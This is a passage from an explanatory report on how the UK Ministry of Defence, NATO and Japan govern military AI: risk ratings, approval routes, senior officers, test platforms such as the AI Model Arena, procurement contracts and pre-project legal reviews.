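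Staff must label documents and images made with AI, and the ministry disclosed that it had used AI to help produce the directive's own cover page and foreword. But the ministry does not centrally track AI use in policy documents (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This may not breach the directive, which excludes low-risk office tools.

Ministry teams must have the same confidence in AI they buy as in AI built for them. They must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence and to justify their use of other companies' software. The origin of all training and test data, and its compliance with law and ministry policy, must be documented. Such documentation is hardly possible for a commercial language model trained on much of the public internet, so a project that uses one would presumably need tailored requirements.

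Contract terms "should" consider access to a supplier's data and algorithms, but this is not mandatory, so a team could sign a contract without that access and later lack the evidence it must have. Suppliers got more public guidance in 2026, when the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub for AI, published a practitioner's handbook. The law firm Burges Salmon considers the handbook an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and show evidence for it.

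Under one firm rule in the directive, staff must not adopt AI for an application if the "assurance risk" is too high. The ministry uses this term for the weaker evidence in parts of an AI system's assurance case. This happens because engineers can trace a requirement in ordinary software to the code that fulfills it, but often can't do the same in a trained model.

### The ethical risk assessment

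A project must assess its ethical risks at the start and again when changes to its scope or outputs could alter the risk. *How often are ethical risk assessments required?*, a page on the British training site, gives examples such as moving software from office work to operations, giving it the ability to learn, and deploying it somewhere with different laws.

The rating combines the impact of a harm with its likelihood. It is based on residual risk, which assumes that safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This lets the approver judge the risk people would face in practice, and a team that adds good safeguards can get a lower rating. If the ministry rated risk without safeguards, nearly every system connected with weapons would get the top rating, however carefully engineers designed it.

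| Residual risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defense-wide body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The project's own organization, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Ethical risk can move a project up this table even when its cost would not, so cheap software could go to a minister.

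Paul Lincoln left his post as second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil service roles, in spring 2025 while the ministry was "streamlining" its leadership (Markson, 2025, *MoD second perm sec departs as department 'streamlines' leadership*). The published directive still sends the riskiest projects to that post, so it is unclear who now approves them.

AI merits "special attention" under the directive if it is used for kinetic effects, meaning physical force such as gunfire, or in novel or contentious ways. The directive requires referral to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". Read literally, this condition applies to weapons too, so a weapon with a moderate rating might not need referral. The training page *How can the MOD AI Principles help me* omits the condition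 and treats all special-attention uses as needing further review. The training page's stricter reading makes more sense, because otherwise the special-attention category would add little to the rating.

If a project's risks become unacceptable, staff must safely halt development or deployment, whatever the project's rating. This applies when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is occurring or there is a catastrophic risk. Work can resume only when staff can manage the risk well enough. This requirement is stronger than anything in the American toolkit, but the directive doesn't name the person who has to order the halt.

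### What is known of Part 2

Part 2 is called the "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit", according to *JSP 936*, another page on the training site. The public can see some of its contents there. A team begins with five questions:

- What are you trying to achieve?
- Why are you using AI?
- Who might it affect, and how?
- Where will people probably use it?
- How might it fail, and what would follow?

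The last question covers the consequences of *not* using the system, so a team can count lives that a faster warning might save. The team keeps its answers in a log and adds evidence as the project goes on. Part 2 also contains a page of questions for each principle and a tool for identifying the people affected. *How do you identify ethical risk?* mentions one-page cards on how to consult them. A separate library of earlier projects, also closed to the public, shows teams which safeguards others chose.

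An early version had two stages, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). Every project did a quick first assessment, and those rated "medium or higher" then brought in experts. "High" and "very high" risks needed more senior approval. These labels differ from the directive's five ratings. The directive is also inconsistent in its own terms, since it requires the owners of "medium or high risk" projects to inform a senior officer without explaining whether "medium" means the same as "moderate".

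The most important omission is a scale showing which combinations of impact and likelihood count as major. The training site refers readers to the ministry's general risk policy for the calculation, but neither the site nor the directive includes the scale. In May 2024, after staff had received the directive, the ministry's advisers described setting thresholds as an "ongoing process". They also warned against reducing the assessment to a tick-box exercise. Publishing the scale without project ratings would let outsiders see how the ministry ranks different harms, and it would reveal much less to an enemy than a library of real projects, which could expose weaknesses.

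According to the training site, urgent purchases can require an "amended approach to risk handling and ownership". This could change who accepts the risk when testers have the least time. The minutes of the panel's discussion of such purchases record that trading robustness and reliability for speed would be questionable.

### The Responsible AI Senior Officer

Each of the ministry's main organizations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its AI projects have adequate assurance. The officer must also see that projects identify and manage any tradeoff between ethics and military effectiveness. When a system moves from developers to an operational unit, the receiving organization's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it, so a named person could refuse the system. If the AI comes from abroad, the officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

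According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), these officers are not testers or certifiers, and project owners manage most risks locally and escalate the more serious ones. The approval table does not list the officers separately. Each organization's executive board must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

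The directive recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and an independent assurance mechanism for large or ethically risky projects. The ethics manager may hold another job, such as safety manager. The Ministry of Defence explains that the ethics panel has no decision-making authority, so the panel can't substitute for an independent check on individual projects.

### Two cases in the table

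Without the official scale, any worked example needs an invented one. Suppose the teams score impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, as the boat-finding team did. On the invented scale, a result of 1 to 4 is minor, 5 to 9 moderate, 10 to 14 major, 15 to 19 severe, and 20 or more critical.

The first project is a personnel-screening tool. The Army wants a language model to score 1,000 applications for 200 places on a technical course. The second is the targeting aid.

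| | Screening tool | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | The model unfairly rejects suitable people | An operator attacks civilians |
| Impact | 3 | 5 |
| Likelihood without safeguards | 4 | 4 |
| Risk without safeguards | 12, major | 20, critical |
| Likelihood with safeguards | 2 | 2 |
| Residual risk | 6, moderate | 10, major |
| Approval | Army management | Defense-wide committee |

The screening team learns that past selectors favored men, so a model trained on their choices might do the same. The team must analyze this bias and give applicants a clearly signposted way to seek redress. Staff will read every application the model recommends rejecting, which halves the estimated likelihood of unfair rejection and keeps the decision inside the Army.

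But busy staff may just agree with the model. The team could check by planting 50 strong applications among those with low scores. If the staff identify only 10, the safeguard is failing, and the likelihood should probably go back to 4. The project would then need approval from a defense-wide committee.

For the targeting aid, the team plans to limit flights to areas with few civilians and to have a second analyst confirm each target. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the ministry's panel in December 2025 that a false output from such software causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The safeguards therefore have to help people challenge or disregard the software, but an operator with ten seconds to decide may not have time to do either. Panel members added that AI used long before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence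 on it.

If the team lowered the likelihood from 2 to 1, the score would fall to 5, and the Army could approve software that helps choose targets. The real scale may prevent this by giving more weight to deaths. Referral to the policy team would also protect against it, if the targeting aid counts as AI in kinetic effects. The team that set the score could argue that it doesn't, because the software only supplies information.

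Still, the British process has the advantage of covering both projects. American senior review would not cover the screening tool, nor would it cover the targeting aid as long as an operator picked each target.

The first assessment's rating is less reliable because it is made at the outset, when the safeguards may only be planned, but assumes that they work. The people who estimate the safeguards' effect also have an interest in a rating that keeps approval close to their own team. The directive requires risk management throughout a system's life, so a team that finds a failed safeguard should revise its rating, but this depends on the team looking for failures.

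The ministry could reduce this problem while still using residual risk. It could require teams to also report the rating without safeguards, so that a drop from critical to moderate would attract attention. It could also require independent assurance whenever safeguards lower the level of approval needed. The Army could then approve the screening tool only after someone outside the project had confirmed that staff do rescue good applications.

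## How far has the UK carried its directive out?

By late 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence had appointed the senior officers its AI directive calls for and built early versions of several tools that were missing in 2024. But it had released very little about how individual projects fared. There is no known public count of AI projects by risk rating, or public example of officials refusing or halting a project because of the directive.

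### The officers' first year

In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork*, a report on the first year of the Responsible AI Senior Officers. Seventeen organizations had appointed one, including the three armed services, the ministry's purchasing and research bodies, its police force and a steel company. A minority of the organizations weren't using AI yet, so their officers had little to oversee.

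The ministry used the yearly statements that the directive requires to describe its progress.

| Duty | What the ministry reported | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint senior officers | 17 organizations have one | How much time and support each officer has |
| Provide yearly statements | A summary of the main findings | How many organizations sent one, and the evidence behind them |
| Train staff | More than half of the organizations have introduced AI ethics guidance and training | How many people have completed it |
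| Assess ethical risks | A toolkit exists, and practice varies between organizations | How many projects received each rating or went to ministers |
| Deal with unsafe systems | The ministry will strengthen existing routes for raising concerns | Incidents, halted projects and requirements that teams "tailored" |

The ministry concluded that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity". Outsiders can't check this, because the report contains no figures for either. The officers were also describing their own organizations. In all the statements, they did admit one serious problem, a shortage of qualified people. In some organizations, technical experts help the senior officer on top of their normal jobs.

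The report has few examples and doesn't identify any AI systems. In the most specific example, working-level officers pass on guidance, report AI incidents and take problems to the senior officer, much as safety officers do. The ministry calls this a "model for success" but doesn't explain where it was tried or what it achieved. The ministry also promises to carry out the report's recommendations, but no section of the report lists them.

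The ministry may also have defined its senior officers' role more narrowly than the directive requires. In May 2024 their title was "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer". The 2025 report describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", and excludes responsibility for assuring or deploying individual systems. But the directive requires the officer in an organization that receives a system to understand and accept the risk of using it. An officer who takes the report's description literally might hesitate to refuse a system that a project team wants to hand over.

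### Two early starters

The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, which manages submarine programs, started carrying out the directive before it was public. Both gave presentations at a May 2024 meeting, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024).

The Army was setting up an AI center to help its senior officer manage risks and to compile a complete overview of the Army's AI projects. The submarine agency already had strong safety procedures, so it planned to add questions about AI to them. It also repeated the government's commitment to keep humans in control of British nuclear weapons.

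The agency's approach avoids a second set of committees and draws on people who are used to deciding how much risk to tolerate. Its weakness is that a safety board may know a lot about machinery but little about training data. The minutes don't show whether this caused trouble, because they describe the two organizations' plans and procedures but don't follow an AI system through them.

The panel also discussed urgent purchases, where testers may not have time to establish how predictable a system is. One suggestion was to compensate by making the system easier to explain. This might work for a simple model, but if nobody can explain a model's decisions, explanation can't make up for the shorter testing.

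### How much evidence is enough?

The Defence AI Centre has produced an assurance framework, still in an early version, to help teams follow the directive. It includes a model card template, a risk assessment process based on the directive's five ratings, and guidance on questions to ask, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026).

The framework has no published minimum standard of evidence for each rating. For example, if the targeting aid described earlier has a "major" risk rating, its team can't look up the confidence level its trials must reach. CSIS recommends that the center publish these minimums. Suppliers would then also know what to prepare.

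*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, also found that teams need more help. It reviewed the directive's requirements and identified eight areas of difficulty, including whether evidence and arguments are adequate, how to manage evidence, how people interact with AI, and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow consider the directive a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organizational skills. Because they analyzed the directive's text, their review can show where teams will probably struggle, but not how often.

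### Buying in the expertise

A ministry that is short of qualified staff could pay outside companies to check its AI. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) examines why the ministry doesn't do this more, using published documents and 15 interviews with officials and companies. The study comes from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, with support from Imperial College London.

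Interviewees described AI assurance in defense as "nascent" and "not mature", although they saw "pockets of excellence" in the ministry's testing and legal review of technology in general. The intelligence agencies were further ahead because they had adopted AI early and trained their own staff. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has publicly released Bailo, a tool that stores models with their model cards and supports a technical review and a policy review of each one. The police, by contrast, outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which hired a private company.

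Several things limit what assurance companies can offer the ministry:

- They often can't see the training data or learn how troops will use a system.
- Official guidance is too general to tell them what a system has to achieve.
- No certification scheme lets them prove that their work is good.
- Short contracts give them little reason to develop a service that may end after a pilot.

Officials on the buying side struggle to tell a good service from a poor one, and some assume that any system the ministry buys has already been checked. Secrecy narrows the choice to companies with cleared staff. Much of the money for autonomous systems was not due until 2027. One interviewee said people in defense see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem", which they value less than delivering something.

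Some of these problems reinforce each other. Until officials set a required standard, they can't compare companies, and companies can't design a reliable service. The minimum standards that CSIS recommends would therefore help both.

One interviewee described an ambition for the government to set the criteria and thresholds, contractors to test against them, and the government to validate the results. This would stop a contractor from choosing its own pass mark. But validation requires experts inside the ministry or a second outside tester, so outsourcing can reduce the staff shortage without ending it. CSIS adds that the ministry should be able to hire testers separately from the company that built the system, which would make it easier for the testers to report bad results.

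With only 15 interviews, Karner and colleagues can identify obstacles but can't show which matter most. Companies that sell assurance also have an interest in persuading officials to buy more of it. The staff shortage is better established, because the ministry's own officers reported it too.

### The AI Model Arena

The ministry's most visible new tool is the AI Model Arena, a secure platform on which suppliers run their models on military tasks. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced it in November 2025, and it went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. The center runs the platform and developed it with a government investment fund and the British AI company Advai. It builds on an earlier trial in which the Royal Navy and Advai tested models from several suppliers side by side.

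The Arena can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Suppliers receive feedback, and the best models move on to other programs for further development.

The four categories mostly produce evidence for the British "reliability" principle. Bias has no category of its own, although testers could look for it by comparing a model's performance on different kinds of target. The categories also do not cover whether operators understand a model or can control it.

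The top score among many models also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 90 percent, and the Arena tests each on 400 images. Chance alone would typically move a score up or down by about 1.5 percentage points. If the models' errors were unrelated, the top score would be about 94 percent, even though no model was better than the rest. Officials could avoid being misled by testing the finalists again on new images, which would also catch suppliers who had used the feedback to tune their models to the first test.

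The Defence AI Centre expects the Arena eventually to provide "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. In the same announcement, it describes the Arena as a step before the "more comprehensive testing" that precedes deployment. The second description is more realistic. Karner and colleagues note that this kind of competition is poorly suited to AI built into a larger platform, and Hogan Lovells notes that tests before deployment can't establish how people will later use a tool.

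No known general rule requires suppliers to go through the Arena to win a contract, but individual competitions can require it. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* (2026) invited suppliers to compete for a contract to provide image recognition for a swarm of autonomous drones. They had to register on the Arena before the first stage, which was due to run from 16 September to 11 October. The ministry would assess how the models performed rather than rely on written proposals alone.

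Suppliers who reached the second stage would work with military users and more representative data for about two weeks. This should better show which models would work in the field. But the competition concerns only part of the swarm, and a model that recognizes vehicles well could still be used in a swarm whose drones coordinate badly. The ministry would need separate tests of the whole swarm to meet the directive's requirements.

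### Why monitoring has not reached the contracts

CSIS found that the directive's duty to monitor AI after deployment had not yet become concrete contract terms, for several reasons:

- The ministry's standard contract conditions deal with patents, designs and technical documents. Nobody designed them for training data or model weights, the values a model learns in training.
- The purchasing process was designed for physical equipment, and contracts too often treat upkeep of a model as an optional extra.
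- Buyers often lack technical knowledge. A parliamentary inquiry in 2025 found that AI experts had limited influence on purchasing decisions.

Suppose the targeting aid identifies 99 percent of vehicles correctly when it arrives. Six months later, the enemy has changed its camouflage and the figure is 93 percent. The directive requires staff to notice and respond, but the supplier only has to do what the contract specifies. If the contract doesn't cover retraining, the ministry may have to negotiate a price while troops wait, and it may not have the data it would need to hire another company.

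The ministry acknowledged part of this problem in *Laying the Groundwork*, reporting that its organizations had a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms". It encouraged the senior officers to work with purchasing staff on suitable wording and suggested using existing questionnaires and model cards. It promised forums where organizations could share what they had learned about suppliers. It did not commit to a standard monitoring clause, so each organization may have to write its own.

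Standard terms have become more important because the ministry is buying faster. Since April 2026, it has been able to buy software and AI through a three-month process. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of six and a half years. A team with three months has little time to draft unusual clauses but could copy a standard one.

CSIS wants every AI contract to include money for monitoring and retraining. It also recommends that contracts specify what will trigger a decision on retraining, such as a drop in accuracy or an incident report, and who will make that decision. For larger contracts, it proposes that a neutral third party hold copies of the training data and model weights in case the supplier fails or refuses access.

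These proposals are practical, but CSIS would have the Responsible AI Senior Officers make routine retraining decisions, which conflicts with the ministry's view that their role isn't operational or technical. An officer responsible for the whole Army could also hardly track every model's accuracy. The official who owns a project's risk seems a better choice, with the senior officer checking that every contract names someone to make these decisions.

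CSIS also proposes a quicker approval route for routine updates, such as retraining on new data for the same use. The European Defence Agency noted in 2025 that military models need updates too often to go through full approval each time. Even if the quicker route dropped other checks, it would still have to test the retrained model's old abilities, as the directive requires.

### The review due in 2026

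The Ministry of Defence's directive, *JSP 936 Part 1*, was due for its two-yearly review by November 2026. In early December, version 1.1 was still the latest known public version, and there was no known announcement that the review had taken place. The ministry may have done the review internally, since it gave staff the original directive months before publishing it.

The Ministry of Defence's priorities have since changed. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from the ministry's leaders to staff, called for faster adoption and asked people "to be bold". It announced a new strategic approach to AI and a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which later sponsored the drone competition. It also promised to develop a "legal and ethical framework" for using AI. The letter mentions neither the directive nor the senior officers, so it is unclear whether this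 framework would support, amend or replace the directive.

The letter's main promise on testing is to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, tools that can "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Such tools could help buyers reject weak models early, but they would be less useful for the directive's harder requirements, which depend on where a particular system will operate and who will use it.

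The government changed later in 2026, and Cole and Wilkinson wrote in October that the new one had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), published the same month by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticized the ministry for secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. The lack of project figures supports the complaint about secrecy. It also makes the strength of the safeguards hard to judge, because outsiders can't see how often staff apply them.

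A review would at least have to settle whether the riskiest projects still go to the second permanent secretary, since none of the five leaders who signed the June letter holds that post. The drone competition is due to enter its third stage in early 2027. If the swarm's residual risk is severe or critical, the team will need to know whose approval to seek.

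## What did NATO's review board produce?

The British ministry can order its staff to follow a directive, but NATO has much less authority over its members' armed forces. It can set rules for its own headquarters, commands and agencies, which it calls the "NATO Enterprise", and for the shared systems they buy. Member countries buy their own equipment under their own laws. In the 2021 strategy, NATO and its members promised that their AI would follow the six principles. But the strategy includes no penalty for breaking that promise, and NATO added that the principles "do not affect or supersede existing obligations".

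In October 2022, NATO's defense ministers endorsed a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into working methods. Four years later, the board's clearest known result is a toolkit that isn't public. The board was due to finish a certification standard by the end of 2023, but there is no public sign that it did.

### The board and its powers

Each ally nominates one board member, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society. NATO (2023) reported that the board included lawyers, engineers, ethics experts and military personnel. Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined the alliance, took part as invitees.

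The board's founding text, which NATO dated 13 October 2022, sets out different expectations for NATO's own bodies and for the allies:

- People in charge of NATO's AI projects will "periodically complete self-assessments" of how well they follow the principles.
- NATO bodies will comply with the certification standard, "once issued".
- Allies may use the board's toolkits and recommendations if they wish.

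The self-assessments have the same weakness as the Pentagon's toolkit. The founding text doesn't specify how often project owners must complete them, who checks the answers, or what happens if they are bad.

The functions NATO gave the board do not include approving or rejecting systems. The board does collect information from this work and share it with the allies, so a poor self-assessment might embarrass a project's owners. But there are no known public results from the self-assessments, and no public count of how many project owners have completed one.

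### A certification standard due in 2023

The certification standard would have put more pressure on projects, because NATO's bodies would have had to comply with it. The board planned a "process standard", which covers how an organization builds and manages AI rather than what score a model must reach. It might require the boat-finding team from the toolkit example to test each type of boat separately, using photographs the developers had never seen, but it would not set a minimum recall. This approach suits an alliance because each country can keep its own pass marks, but a team could follow every step and still produce a poor model.

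The board began work on the standard on 7 February 2023. It was meant for both companies and public institutions, and would cover data projects as well as AI. NATO wanted the standard to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", especially for governability, traceability and reliability. On 28 November, a NATO assistant secretary general still expected the board to finish by the end of the year, according to C4ISRNET.

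There is no known announcement that the board produced the certification standard. In a May 2024 presentation, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, Mimi Nguyen (2024), a NATO adviser on data and AI, listed the main milestones in the alliance's policies since 2021, and the standard was not among them. In its revised AI strategy that July, NATO still said it needed to develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices" for certification.

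The latest evidence is NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a web page updated on 30 November 2026. Its timeline lists the start of work on the standard but not its completion. The timeline also lists much smaller events, such as the launch of a web portal for companies in March 2026, so it would probably have listed the standard's completion too.

NATO may have issued the standard internally, made it part of the toolkit or abandoned it. An internal version could still bind NATO's own bodies, but most companies could not design products to meet a standard they had never seen. As far as outsiders can tell, the duty to comply has therefore never taken effect.

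The words "once issued" also meant that NATO's bodies could keep buying AI with only self-assessments until the board finished. NATO could have avoided this by requiring these bodies to follow an ally's existing test rules in the meantime.

### The toolkit shared with the Pentagon

The board's first task was to produce toolkits, and at least one exists. Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, told a conference in late 2024 that his team had developed a version of its toolkit with NATO. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* reports that they started from the American version and mapped it to NATO's principles. Johnson said the NATO version was not public.

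The NATO version presumably needed more questions about national and international law, because NATO has a separate principle on lawfulness. Outsiders can't check this, or find out whether any project has used the toolkit and changed its system as a result.

The two versions may also differ now. In 2025 the Pentagon narrowed the range of harms that teams should consider, and it is unclear whether NATO did the same. If it did not, NATO could ask an American company about more kinds of harm than the Pentagon would.

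Under the founding text, the toolkits are for NATO's bodies and any allies that want them. Only the certification standard was mandatory, so the toolkits can't take its place unless NATO makes them compulsory.

### Plans for shared testing

In its 2021 strategy, NATO mentioned AI test centers and promised "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the 2024 revision went into much more detail. The revision calls for the main parts of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Allied test facilities should be able to determine whether an AI application is safe to use and follows NATO's principles.

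The plan relies on test centers connected with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO agency that helps companies develop technology for defense. By March 2024, DIANA's network had 182 test centers in 28 countries, although they test many technologies besides AI.

This gives NATO access to a lot of equipment and expertise, but it doesn't make test results comparable. One center might report that a model recognizes 99 percent of vehicles in clear weather, while another reports 93 percent for a different model in fog. A buyer couldn't tell which model was better. In the 2024 strategy, NATO set no common test procedure, pass mark or deadline, and conceded that it needed to learn more about which skilled testers and certification bodies existed.

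NATO's more recent plans are concrete, though they concern new technology in general. Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025, allies aim to bring new products into their armed forces within 24 months. The plan encourages them to "accept risk" but also promises NATO "standards of approval that build trust". In March 2026, a NATO test range in Latvia began its first test campaign for uncrewed systems. That July, NATO announced a marketplace for NATO-tested counter-drone equipment.

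NATO's summary of these plans doesn't connect the approvals to the AI principles. A NATO-tested label on an interceptor might assure a buyer that it can hit a small drone. The buyer would still need to know how often the interceptor's software mistakes a civilian aircraft for a target, and whether operators can recognize and correct the mistake.

The principles also appear in an appendix to the NATO Innovation Fund's responsible investment strategy (NIF, 2026). Through the fund, 24 allies invest €1 billion in start-ups.

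### What NATO required when it bought AI

NATO's own purchases are the best place to look for the principles at work, because NATO writes the requirements and can refuse to pay.

NATO's most important known AI purchase is a version of the Maven Smart System, which its operational command uses for intelligence, targeting and planning. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which runs exercises, calls it the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting (Joint Warfare Centre (2025)). The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys shared information systems, completed the deal with Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO outlined the requirement. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) says commanders will be able to use AI "safely and securely" but mentions neither the principles nor the review board.

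The press release's omission is weak evidence of what the contract requires. NATO may also have done but not published the risk assessment it promised in 2021. The method of purchase is more informative. NATO bought Maven without a competition, and a representative of its operational headquarters said nine NATO countries had already proved the system in use, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. As with the American version, wide use doesn't show how often the system identifies the wrong target.

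Two smaller projects from 2026 have public work statements, and they treat the principles very differently.

The first is a study of how AI could help defend against ballistic missiles. EMW's *2026-0061 Ballistic Missile Defence (BMD) Feasibility Study* (2026), a contractor's posting of the NCIA work statement, includes a task to write a responsible AI framework aligned with NATO's principles and tailored to missile defense. The framework's documentation must cover ethics, explainability and governance. The framework is part of a package of work due on 15 December 2026 and worth half the first year's price. NATO pays that half only after accepting the package.

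This is the clearest known case of NATO funding work to apply its principles. But the work statement doesn't specify what would make the framework good enough, and the project manager decides whether to accept it, rather than the review board or an independent tester. NATO also planned to choose the cheapest bid that met its technical requirements, which gives bidders little reason to exceed them. The framework is also only a document about a prototype. The more important test will come if NATO builds an operational system and has to decide whether to apply the framework to it.

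The work statement calls for contractors to align the framework with existing NATO work. If the board had issued a detailed standard, the contractors could have adapted it, and every later project could have started from the same standard.

The second project is a tool that runs exercises on cyber operations, with AI agents playing at least 20 roles, such as staff officers, alongside human players. HQ Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, the headquarters of NATO's command for developing new capabilities, issued the tender, *AI-Assisted Tabletop Exercise (TTX) Framework for Cyberspace Operations* (2026). Its work statement, acceptance criteria and scoring do not mention the principles, although NATO's general contract terms also apply.

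One of the 100 technical points available to bidders is for a plan to manage risks including AI behavior, invented answers, growth in the number of users, and delays. Since technical quality counts for 70 percent of the final score, that point is worth less than 1 percent of the total. A bidder can win without it, but not with a system that needs an internet connection or outside AI services.

Some of the requirements serve the principles without naming them. Staff running an exercise must be able to override the events the AI generates, adjust its role players and export logs. NATO must also receive the source code, prompts and definitions of the AI agents. These terms support governability and traceability better than a general promise to follow the principles would.

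Lighter rules also make sense for an unclassified tool with no connection to operational systems. But NATO wants to use these exercises to compare ways of organizing its cyber forces. If the AI officers always cooperate more readily than real ones, an exercise could favor a command structure that would fail in practice. NATO could check for this by running some exercises with only human players and comparing the decisions, but the acceptance criteria don't require this.

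NATO's purchase of a new data platform for air command and control shows a better way to gather evidence. In July 2026, NCIA awarded contracts to Anduril, Palantir and Athea. Each company will install its system in NATO's environments, and NATO will evaluate the systems in realistic missions before choosing one, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention AI or the principles, but NATO could use the same method to compare error rates, explanations and shutdown controls while it can still reject a supplier.

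### Would a common standard work?

A common standard could spare suppliers much repeated testing. Suppose ten allies each want 95 percent confidence that a model succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. A supplier testing separately for each ally would need 2,990 trials without a failure. If the allies accepted one another's results, it would need only 299, plus tests for local conditions such as Norwegian snow.

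The other main benefit is trust between allies. Allied forces connect their systems in joint operations, so one country's unreliable model can send false targets to another country's troops. Johnson hoped that if the Pentagon and an ally had similar procedures, the Pentagon might not have to recertify models that the ally had already certified.

Secrecy is probably the hardest obstacle. An ally that accepts a certificate needs to know how the tests worked and where the model failed, but knowing about those failures could also help an enemy. Governments are reluctant to share such information, even with allies. Without it, the receiving country has to trust tests it can't examine.

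NATO also decides by consensus, so a single ally can hold up a standard or insist on weaker wording. The allies don't all review new weapons under the same treaty, so two countries could reach different legal conclusions from the same test results.

The political gap has also widened. European allies assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would keep following the shared principles, according to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS. The brief argues that Washington has since dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy in favor of speed. This is partly right. Hegseth's rejection of "equitable" AI conflicts with NATO's principle on bias, but NSPM-11 still requires AI to be reliable and controllable, so the allies could still agree on those points.

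A narrower standard could therefore start with methods of measurement. NATO already does something similar for language skills. The exercise tender requires contractors' key staff to reach level 3 in listening, speaking, reading and writing English on a NATO scale, or an equivalent, and bidders that don't meet this requirement fail. The scale gives buyers a common way to describe what they need, and each contract sets the required level.

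An AI standard could likewise define how to choose test data, keep it from developers and report errors by type of target. Each ally would set its own pass marks and make its own legal decisions. Secrecy would remain a problem, but joint trials at ranges like the one in Latvia could reduce it by letting testers from several countries observe the same failures.

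## What have other countries built?

Japan and Australia have turned AI principles into procedures for their defense staff. Japan reviews AI weapon projects before they start and can cancel them. Australia requires a named official to answer for each AI system and accept its risks in writing. India has a framework for evaluating military AI, but has made much less public about how it works. In France, a defense ethics committee has given an opinion on autonomy in weapons.

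### Japan: a review before the project starts

*Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025) sets out Japan's procedure. The ministry wants more AI partly because the country's population is falling fast, the minister explained in *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025). The guideline covers defense equipment that uses machine learning, from the first concept to the end of development, and is meant mainly for prototypes. It would not apply to software like the British personnel-screening tool.

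The ministry first sorts projects by whether the AI's output affects a destructive function of the system it belongs to. If it doesn't, the project is low-risk. The boat-finding software from the toolkit example would be low-risk if it only marked photographs for an analyst. The same model would need a review if engineers built it into an armed drone to aim its weapons.

This test covers only the system that contains the AI. A planning tool that ranks targets for a separate missile battery might therefore count as low-risk, even though its mistakes could kill people. American command software can fall outside senior review for a similar reason.

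All other projects go to a legal and policy review before they begin. The reviewers include legal experts and the offices in charge, and they examine the planned functions and uses of the equipment. They have to consider whether the concept:

- distinguishes military targets from civilians and civilian property;
- includes measures to prevent attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm;
- allows for precautions, from choosing a target to carrying out the attack;
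- includes measures to avoid unnecessary suffering;
- leaves room for an appropriate level of human judgment, within a responsible chain of command.

The concept also can't be a lethal autonomous weapon that "operates completely without human involvement". If the reviewers find a project ineligible, the ministry cancels it. The cancellation comes earlier than a refusal in the American senior review, which can happen after prototyping.

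It is less clear which weapons the ban covers. The loitering munition described earlier searches an area for 30 minutes and picks out tanks by itself, but it doesn't operate "completely" without people because a soldier decides when and where to launch it. The reviewers could still conclude that 30 minutes of unsupervised searching leaves too little room for human judgment. The Japanese rule has a firm consequence, but its scope depends on the meaning of "appropriate", as in the American directive.

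A project that passes is classed as high-risk and gets a technical review. Officials with AI expertise question the project office before the project starts and again before design approval, testing and operational use. They can bring in outside experts. Their criteria cover seven areas: human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, transparency, reliability, safety and compliance with the law.

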